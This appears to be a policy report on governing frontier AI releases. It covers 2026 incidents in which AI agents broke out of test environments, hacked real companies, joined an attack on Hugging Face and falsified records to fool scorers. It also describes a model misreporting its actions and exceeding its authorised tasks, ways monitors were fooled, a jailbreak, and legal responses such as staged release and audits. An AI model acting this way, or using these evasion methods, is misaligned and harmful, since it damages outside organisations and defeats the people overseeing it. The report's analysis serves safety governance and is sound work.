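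The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. They reasoned that the research would help everyone on the board, and they were generally inclined to help other agents. A search of the records found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human. Many agents also experimented with falsifying their own records, though nearly always to deceive the scorer rather than people.

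The investigation was unusually open, but it had limits. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI agreed the scope in advance and could remove non-public information. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it responded, and the account of what happened in May comes from OpenAI alone.

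### Breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, had left a connection open.

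Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public repository of Python software, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. A third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped once it identified the target as real. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

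In September Anthropic reported a fourth breach, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had committed in January. The first search had missed it, and staff came across it while gathering records to share with METR. A much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its AI models had breached another company's systems during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the breach to a configuration error. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the other company's internal systems. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026).

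One contractor, Irregular, was involved in the tests at all three companies, and its mistakes may explain much of the pattern. The breaches are therefore weak evidence that developers in general fail to contain their models. They are better evidence about the models' behaviour, because the three companies trained their models separately and all of the models attacked real organisations.

The UK AI Security Institute also reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Because a government body ran that test, rules that cover only a developer's own testing could miss a similar case. The misconduct on record also extends beyond break-ins. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted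 against their users' intentions.

### Faulty tests or unpredicted tendencies

In *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, O'Brien (2026) treats the breakouts as evidence of flawed evaluations rather than rogue models. In July, Anthropic similarly described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). It had told the models to attack a target, wrongly told them they were offline, and never specified which systems were off limits. The models kept to their assigned task and showed no sign of pursuing goals of their own.

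The models also lacked safeguards that are present in ordinary use. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked all three of the breaches it first disclosed. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary use, and found that these could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Both companies ran these tests themselves after the event, and OpenAI calls its results preliminary. The results still suggest that an ordinary customer would be much less likely to see this behaviour.

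The other reading is that the incidents revealed tendencies that evaluations had failed to predict. OpenAI's case supports it best, because nobody had left a connection open and the agents broke out through flaws that OpenAI did not know about. The earliest attempt came from an agent that was filling in a spreadsheet and had not been asked to attack anything. OpenAI later found in its training records that this sort of probing had become more common during one of the training runs behind the internal research model. Agents had sometimes earned a reward for it, which taught the model to do it more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions both the reduced safeguards and the models' misaligned actions.

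Anthropic moved towards the second reading in September. Its July account had relied on the models' reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it had been reckless. The models had also had their normal safety training, so the missing filters do not fully explain what they did.

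Anthropic also wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", which is an evaluation gap. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, but it has since built one. Across 150 simulated runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

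Those percentages do not estimate how often the models would do harm in real use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and, whenever a model caused severe harm, its reasoning had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. A model that does harm when it judges that it is in a test may also do harm when it mistakes a real situation for one, which is almost the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness.

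The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. In simulated software and data work, Mythos 5 tried to cross its sandbox boundary about 60% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Developers can evidently reduce this tendency, at least in simulation.

The two readings are compatible. Faulty set-ups explain how the harm reached outsiders, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. But faulty set-ups do not explain why the models carried on when there were good reasons to stop. That question matters more for a release decision because a model keeps its tendencies after it leaves the test environment. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot".

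### Whether the EU AI Act covers a model in testing

The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents, including how they secure their models and use outside evaluators. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology news site, reports that some legal experts doubt whether the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies, because they think it covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. Article 2(8) gives this view some support because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a provider puts a model on the market.

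A Commission official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. Punto Informatico calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court battles between the Commission and the companies.

The Commission could argue from the same article, which says that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Agents that break into a working company are operating in real-world conditions, but the AI companies could reply that the phrase means a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which they did not intend. The case of GPT-5.6 Sol is more complicated because OpenAI was selling one version of the model while testing another with fewer safeguards. Both companies have also signed the EU's code of practice for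 general-purpose models, which commits them to reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and correcting faults.

Even if the Commission is right, its interpretation applies only once a model has escaped. A developer would have a reason to contain its tests well, since it might be held responsible for the consequences, but the Commission would have no authority over a badly contained test that had not yet caused harm.

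### Where anyone could step in before release

Developers can start reducing the risk during training. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its eight production models carried it out. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in environments that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. Developers can therefore lower the risk by finding and fixing such environments, and by tracking how often agents cheat or probe their surroundings during training. OpenAI had the records it needed to detect an increase in this behaviour, but found it only when it looked back after the attack.

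When developers switch off safeguards for testing, containment has to take their place. Developers and their contractors can confirm before a test that the environment is sealed, tell the model which systems are off limits, and watch the run as it happens. They can also set a trigger that ends the run whenever an agent gains access it should not have. On 27 June, such a trigger would have ended the run that OpenAI's on-call staff allowed to continue.

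Automated monitoring is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%.

The third point is internal use, and some models are never released beyond it. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models at this stage have not necessarily had much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He also suspected that published evaluations did not reflect how developers actually used their models. A developer could require basic safety tests before staff first use a model, and again before giving the model new tools or network access.

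Current laws cover these stages unevenly. The Commission interprets the AI Act as not applying to a test that stays contained. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, requires large developers to assess whether their own internal use of a model could lead to a catastrophe, and to send summaries of those assessments to the state. It does not let the state halt a training run or a test, so that decision remains with the developer.

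## The case for making release conditional

Supporters of conditional release want a developer to earn the right to release a model. They argue that if tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, passing them justifies letting some people use the model under close watch, but not giving it to everyone at once. They say the developer should supply the missing evidence because it built the model, earns money from it and holds the training records.

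At a House hearing in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, said AI "should not be released until we know it's safe", according to The Washington Times (2025). He was arguing for a bill on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as capable as people at every mental task. Taken literally, his rule would block every model, since even a million passed tests can't rule out rare failures. A workable version would require the developer to show that a model is safe enough for a particular use by particular people.

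A safety case is the usual way to show this. The developer states a claim, such as "paying customers can use this coding agent without serious risk of it damaging outside systems". It then breaks the claim into parts, gives evidence for each and lists the assumptions that connect them. One part might be that the agent rarely tries to leave its sandbox, and another that monitoring would stop it if it did. Liu argued that test results certify nothing without a stated reason to think they carry over to deployment, and a safety case is a natural place to state that reason. Reviewers can then challenge that assumption, and everyone can check it against what happens after release.

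OpenAI adopted a version of conditional release in November 2026. Under the policy set out in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it is introducing safety cases that require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it accepts that this will slow its releases. But the company still writes the safety cases and decides whether they are good enough, so it does not have to persuade anyone else.

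### Four kinds of condition

Release conditions differ in what people can use while the evidence comes in, and in what evidence would end the restriction.

| Condition | What people can use meanwhile | Evidence that would lift it | If the evidence never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Nothing new | A corrected model passes the test that the earlier version failed | The model stays unreleased |
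| Staged access | The model, for some users or without its riskiest features | Failure rates among the first users stay below a stated limit, over enough use to measure them | Access stays limited |
| Time-limited permission | The full product, until a set date | A study of real use, agreed before release, gives a good result by that date | Permission ends |
| Withdrawal | An older model, or nothing | The developer fixes the fault, and someone who could reproduce it no longer can | The model stays off |

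The last column shows the practical effect of the burden of proof. In all four rows, missing evidence counts against the developer. Actual laws and regulators often do the opposite.

### The American AI Security Act and the New York ban

The American AI Security Act would put a short delay into US federal law. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The Commerce Department would write the rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.

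The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the agency would have 30 days, with a single 30-day extension. After that, the developer could generally deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

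This exception returns part of the burden of proof to the government. Under American drug law, a company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it, however long that takes. Gottheimer and Lawler would treat the public release of a frontier model more like the start of a drug trial. Their motive is reasonable, because an understaffed agency could otherwise block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. But with the exception, such an agency would let models through when it ran out of time, most likely when several developers applied at once.

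Gottheimer argues for compulsion on the grounds that voluntary arrangements leave the decision with the companies. In the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he said that the president's June 2026 executive order, which invites developers to share models with the government, "lacks real teeth". He also argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

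The bill is poorly suited to closing much of the evaluation gap, because the NSA would test what a model *can* do, while many of the surprises concern what a model *tends* to do. A review of hacking and weapons skills would not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o, and it might have passed a model that misreports its own actions, one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve a release in September. The narrow scope is defensible because a rare tendency may harm few people, whereas someone who wants help with a weapon will deliberately seek out the dangerous capability, however rarely it appears in ordinary use. Reviewers with NSA clearances are also well placed to judge such skills. These are reasons to review capabilities first, but another body would still have to review behaviour.

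The bill also faces a deadline, since it went to two House committees and will lapse on 3 January 2027 if this Congress does not pass it. A Senate bill from December 2024 would have created a safety review office and prohibited the deployment of risky models, but AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct.

New York came closer to a general ban on unsafe release. The RAISE bill, which its legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The definition included some crimes that a model might commit without meaningful human involvement, so it covered models' behaviour as well as their knowledge of weapons. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the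 bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 removed the ban. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much closer to California's and requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

The lost clause was stricter than Gottheimer's bill because it set no time limit after which a developer could ignore the risk, but looser because it had no reviewer. The developer would have judged its own model, and the state's attorney general could have sued if the judgement was unreasonable.

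*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes another federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would restrict systems only after deployment. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other senior officials, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm. The Secretary could therefore respond to behaviour that no test had predicted, if it was dangerous enough.

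### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. This gives it power over models on the market, but developers do not need its approval to release one.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and other information. If those are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific advisers. The evaluators can require access through the model's API or by other technical means, including its source code. The Commission can therefore test the product that is on sale instead of relying on what the developer tested months earlier.

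Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where it considers this necessary and appropriate. A restriction could remove a feature or confine the model to certain customers. A withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also takes the model out of service for people who already have it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, shutting off access does both. If its weights are downloadable, a withdrawal can stop new official downloads, but nobody can reliably delete the copies people already have.

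A developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq reports that the Commission first used its new powers on 29 August, by sending formal requests for information. Such requests are a much milder measure than a recall, and one set included questions about how developers monitor their models after release.

The EU's code of practice adds something like a safety case. Developers that sign it promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to send the AI Office a report with their reasons. As with OpenAI's policy, the developer makes the first judgement, but here the AI Office can read the reasons, evaluate the model and act if those reasons turn out to be wrong.

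### What OpenAI has held back

Most restraint so far has come from developers. In 2026, for example, OpenAI carried out one release in stages, cancelled another and paused training twice.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its GPT-6 Astra model met the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began a limited rollout, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. The general version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. The lasting restriction therefore applied more to a capability than to the number of users.

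OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the plan. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind this behaviour. OpenAI had also been trying to make the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and a more persistent agent may be more likely to continue without permission.

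This is a good example of delaying a release because of a model's behaviour. OpenAI found the problem before release and did not need to show that the model had crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI set the standard itself and also judged that the first model failed to meet it and the second did.

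The first training pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold while the company trained smaller models and looked for more evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

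OpenAI also adopted a rule that puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. When monitoring reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule did not work smoothly on 20 September, when a model in training used a flaw in the network's address look-up system to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later.

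OpenAI then halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and some succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes a statement in which the company said it fixed these weaknesses and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

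Training has since continued without live internet access, and OpenAI says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

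These decisions make it harder to argue that holding back a frontier model is commercially impossible. OpenAI did so repeatedly within a few months, even though it says this significantly hurt its research. Supporters of binding conditions would reply that a company under more financial pressure or less public scrutiny might have chosen differently, and that no law would have stopped it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

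The US government has also taken a commercial frontier model out of service, though without a law designed for the purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while the less restricted Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners for cyber defence. Three days later the government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

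The order was an export control, a legal tool for keeping sensitive technology from foreigners. A US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

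The evidence turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new.

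By Anthropic's account, this was barely an evaluation gap. Before launch, the company, two governments and outside firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Anthropic said at release that people would probably find narrow jailbreaks, and someone later found one. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, would have contradicted the evaluation much more seriously. However, this account comes from the company whose product the government had removed, and the Commerce Department may have had information it did not share.

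The suspension ended in stages. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes the Commerce Secretary as saying that his department worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, which is language closer to licensing than to export policy.

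The fix, a new classifier, also blocks more harmless coding requests, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending computer systems. Nobody had announced in advance what finding would trigger a suspension or what result would end one. Anthropic responded by proposing a common severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale would score how much new capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

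Anthropic supports a law that would let the government block unsafe deployments through a transparent process based on technical facts. Supporters of conditional release can cite the case as evidence for legislation, because the government intervened even without a statute, using a tool unsuited to the purpose and no published standard. Opponents can reply that officials might act just as hastily with a statute.

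### The blocks on Grok

Some governments have acted on much stronger evidence about deployed behaviour. In early January 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, many of which appeared publicly on the social network X. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week.

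Anyone could see the images, so officials did not have to infer anything from a test. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users and then said it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access to Grok later in January, and Indonesia did so on 1 February after X described its new measures in a letter. Indonesia made the restored access conditional, keeping the right to block Grok again if it found further violations.

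The blocks show that a country can act quickly without its own evaluators when the harm is visible. They are a poor model for handling faults that users cannot see, such as an agent that conceals what it has done. A national block also leaves the product unchanged elsewhere, and people can often get round the block with software that hides their location.

### Makena and the cost of a weak deadline

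Drug regulators have long let people use a product while its maker gathers better evidence. Under the FDA's accelerated approval programme, a company can sell a drug for a serious condition based on an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit exists. Like a safety evaluation, the early measure stands in for an outcome that nobody has yet observed.

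The FDA approved Makena in this way in February 2011. Doctors gave the weekly injection to pregnant women who had previously had a premature birth. In the main trial, of 463 women, 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The FDA treated fewer early births as a likely sign of healthier babies and required another trial to check.

That trial was much larger, with about 1,700 women in nine countries, and its results came out in 2019. Among women on the drug, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, against 11.5% on the placebo, and the babies' health did not differ significantly either. The drug had failed its confirmatory test, but it stayed on sale. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the maker contested it, and the agency held a hearing in October 2022. The agency withdrew approval in April 2023, about four years after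 the result and twelve years after the drug went on sale.

Approving Makena had made the evidence harder to collect. Once American doctors could prescribe the drug, many women had little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and fewer than a quarter of the participants were in the United States. The maker could then argue that the trial had studied the wrong population. An AI developer could make a similar argument if it chose its measure of success only after seeing how people used the model.

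The drug Makena stayed on the market after failing to meet the condition of its approval. The FDA had to win a case for removal, and the maker kept selling the drug in the meantime. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and simplified the withdrawal procedure. A comparable rule for AI would require the developer to set up its measurements before launch and to fix the date and the passing result in advance. A developer that missed the date or the passing result would lose its permission automatically.

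The deadlines would have to be far shorter than in medicine. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived 75 days after GPT-6 Astra began its rollout, so even a six-month deadline could fall after people had moved to another model. Short deadlines would be easier to meet than in medicine, because a popular chatbot has more conversations in a day than a drug trial has patients, and a developer that hosts its model can remove it in hours. But Makena's delays came mostly from legal procedure, and an AI developer could also spend years on appeals.

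### Whether a limited release produces enough evidence

Critics of staged access argue that testing a model with a small group of users provides little evidence about what will happen when many people use it. Rare failures appear only over a great many conversations, and a few hand-picked companies will not use a chatbot as the public does. A cautious release could therefore keep a model restricted for lack of evidence that only a wider release would produce.

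The arithmetic supports staged access for common and moderately rare failures. In the earlier example, 10,000 clean tests could not rule out 3,000 failures a day on a service with ten million daily conversations. If the developer first releases the model to a random 1% of users, there would be at most about 30 failures a day in 100,000 conversations. After 30 days without a failure, the developer has data from three million conversations, and the upper bound on the failure rate falls to one in a million, or ten failures a day at full scale.

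The month at 1% would have exposed people to at most about 900 failures, compared with 90,000 for a month of full release. The developer could then widen access in steps, say to 10% and then to everyone, and stop whenever the number of failures rose above a limit it had published. This works only if the developer measures the right thing, which OpenAI did not do in its trial of the GPT-4o update.

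The calculation also depends on choosing users at random. At the White House's request, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. Companies like these can tell a developer a lot about professional use, but a release limited to them is less likely to reach a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night. Effects such as emotional reliance may also take months to build up, however large the group is.

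Attackers are the hardest people to sample, because a random 1% of users may contain very few of them and a list of trusted partners should contain none. The government learned of Amazon's jailbreak within three days of Fable 5's general release, despite all the hours of testing beforehand. Developers can partly make up for the shortage of attackers by inviting attacks during the restricted stage. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it opened a programme for security researchers to submit jailbreaks. A developer could run such a programme before general release, alongside a trial with ordinary users, and widen access only if both gave good results.

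## The case for independent audits

Conditional release needs someone to judge whether a developer has met the conditions, and so far that has usually been the developer. The developer chooses the tests, runs them, interprets the results and then sells the model. Supporters of independent audits want outsiders to check the results and whether they still hold once people use the model.

Independent audits matter even when developers are honest. OpenAI judged the GPT-4o update by much the same user approval that had helped to train it, and an outsider might have objected. A company close to a launch also has commercial reasons to interpret unclear results favourably.

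AI developers still usually evaluate their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper on ICML's website, traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and finds that 68% were internal.

The count gives every test equal weight, though one good outside test may be worth ten internal ones. But different developers keep using the same few outside groups, and developers fund some of them.

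Outside evaluators also vary in how independent they are. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes between evaluation by the developer's own staff, by contractors, and by people with no tie to the developer. Contractors bring extra skill but have an incentive to please the developer, who is their client. Independent researchers don't have this conflict of interest, and there are far more of them than any company could employ, so together they are likely to try things that the developer's staff did not think of.

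Drug companies run their own trials, as Makena's maker did, and the regulator examines the data. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* therefore goes too far in claiming that every other high-stakes industry has taken measurement away from the companies being measured. The comparison with other industries supports outside checks on developers' tests more than a ban on testing by developers.

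Developers accept much of the case for independent audits. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments can help confirm safety claims "where appropriate", and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls them critical. The dispute is mostly over who decides when an assessment is appropriate, what the assessors may see and whether they can publish it.

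### Testing models, auditing procedures and embedding evaluators

People use "audit" for several kinds of work that need very different access.

| Work | Question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What can the model do, and how does it tend to behave? | The version going on sale, a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, and enough time and computing power |
| Auditing procedures | Does the developer do what its safety framework promises? | Internal test results, records of decisions, incidents and version changes, and interviews with staff |
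| Embedding evaluators | Do the safeguards work on the systems that the developer's own staff and agents use? | Live internal systems, unreleased models, training records and staff, much as an employee would have them |

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with fairly good access. OpenAI gave it API access to the final version and to one without safeguards, and shared the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. Many evaluators get less access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders often receive limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

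Even generous access to a model reveals little about the company that develops it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside assessments focus on what models can do and, increasingly, on how they tend to behave, but comparatively little on how companies manage risk. It also finds that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them. An accurate assessment can therefore be out of date within a month.

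The strongest example of what embedding assessors adds comes from March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws. Changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read when they run) made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so that it was much less likely to be monitored. METR thought this would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone testing the model through an API would have had no reason to look for it.

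Evaluators embedded in a company may learn trade secrets by accident, and staff have to spend time helping them. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, limits on what evaluators can take off the premises, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. US law already bars certain senior bank examiners for a year from taking paid work with a bank they supervised.

### What the rules require

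Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to their own evaluations. The code makes exceptions for models that are similarly safe to one already assessed, and for developers that could not find a suitable evaluator after searching. Under the code, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term, which leaves the most contested point open to negotiation.

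According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission annual independent audits and publish summaries of them. Developers must also publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

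The Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has complied with the law, not whether its model is safe. A company could pass by carefully following a weak framework. The developer also chooses and hires the auditor. The audit could still catch a company that skipped a test it had promised, or kept using a safeguard after learning that it did not work, if the company's framework covered these matters.

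As State Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have rewarded developers for submitting to scrutiny, but it would also have given certifiers an incentive to attract customers by being lenient. The scheme's value would have depended on how readily the state removed bad certifiers.

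AB 1405, a bill from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would address a problem that an audit requirement creates, which is that almost any consultancy can call itself an AI auditor. It would not require developers to hire an auditor.

### The promises of employee-level access

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedded evaluators at AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. He argued that embedding evaluators would give outsiders the access they need to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to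 do the same.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

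METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Few evaluators have such terms, and METR is the only group in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

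OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November:

- **Apollo Research** will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether models have tried this in tests or internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.
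- **Transluce** will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and the two intend a longer assessment in early 2027.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

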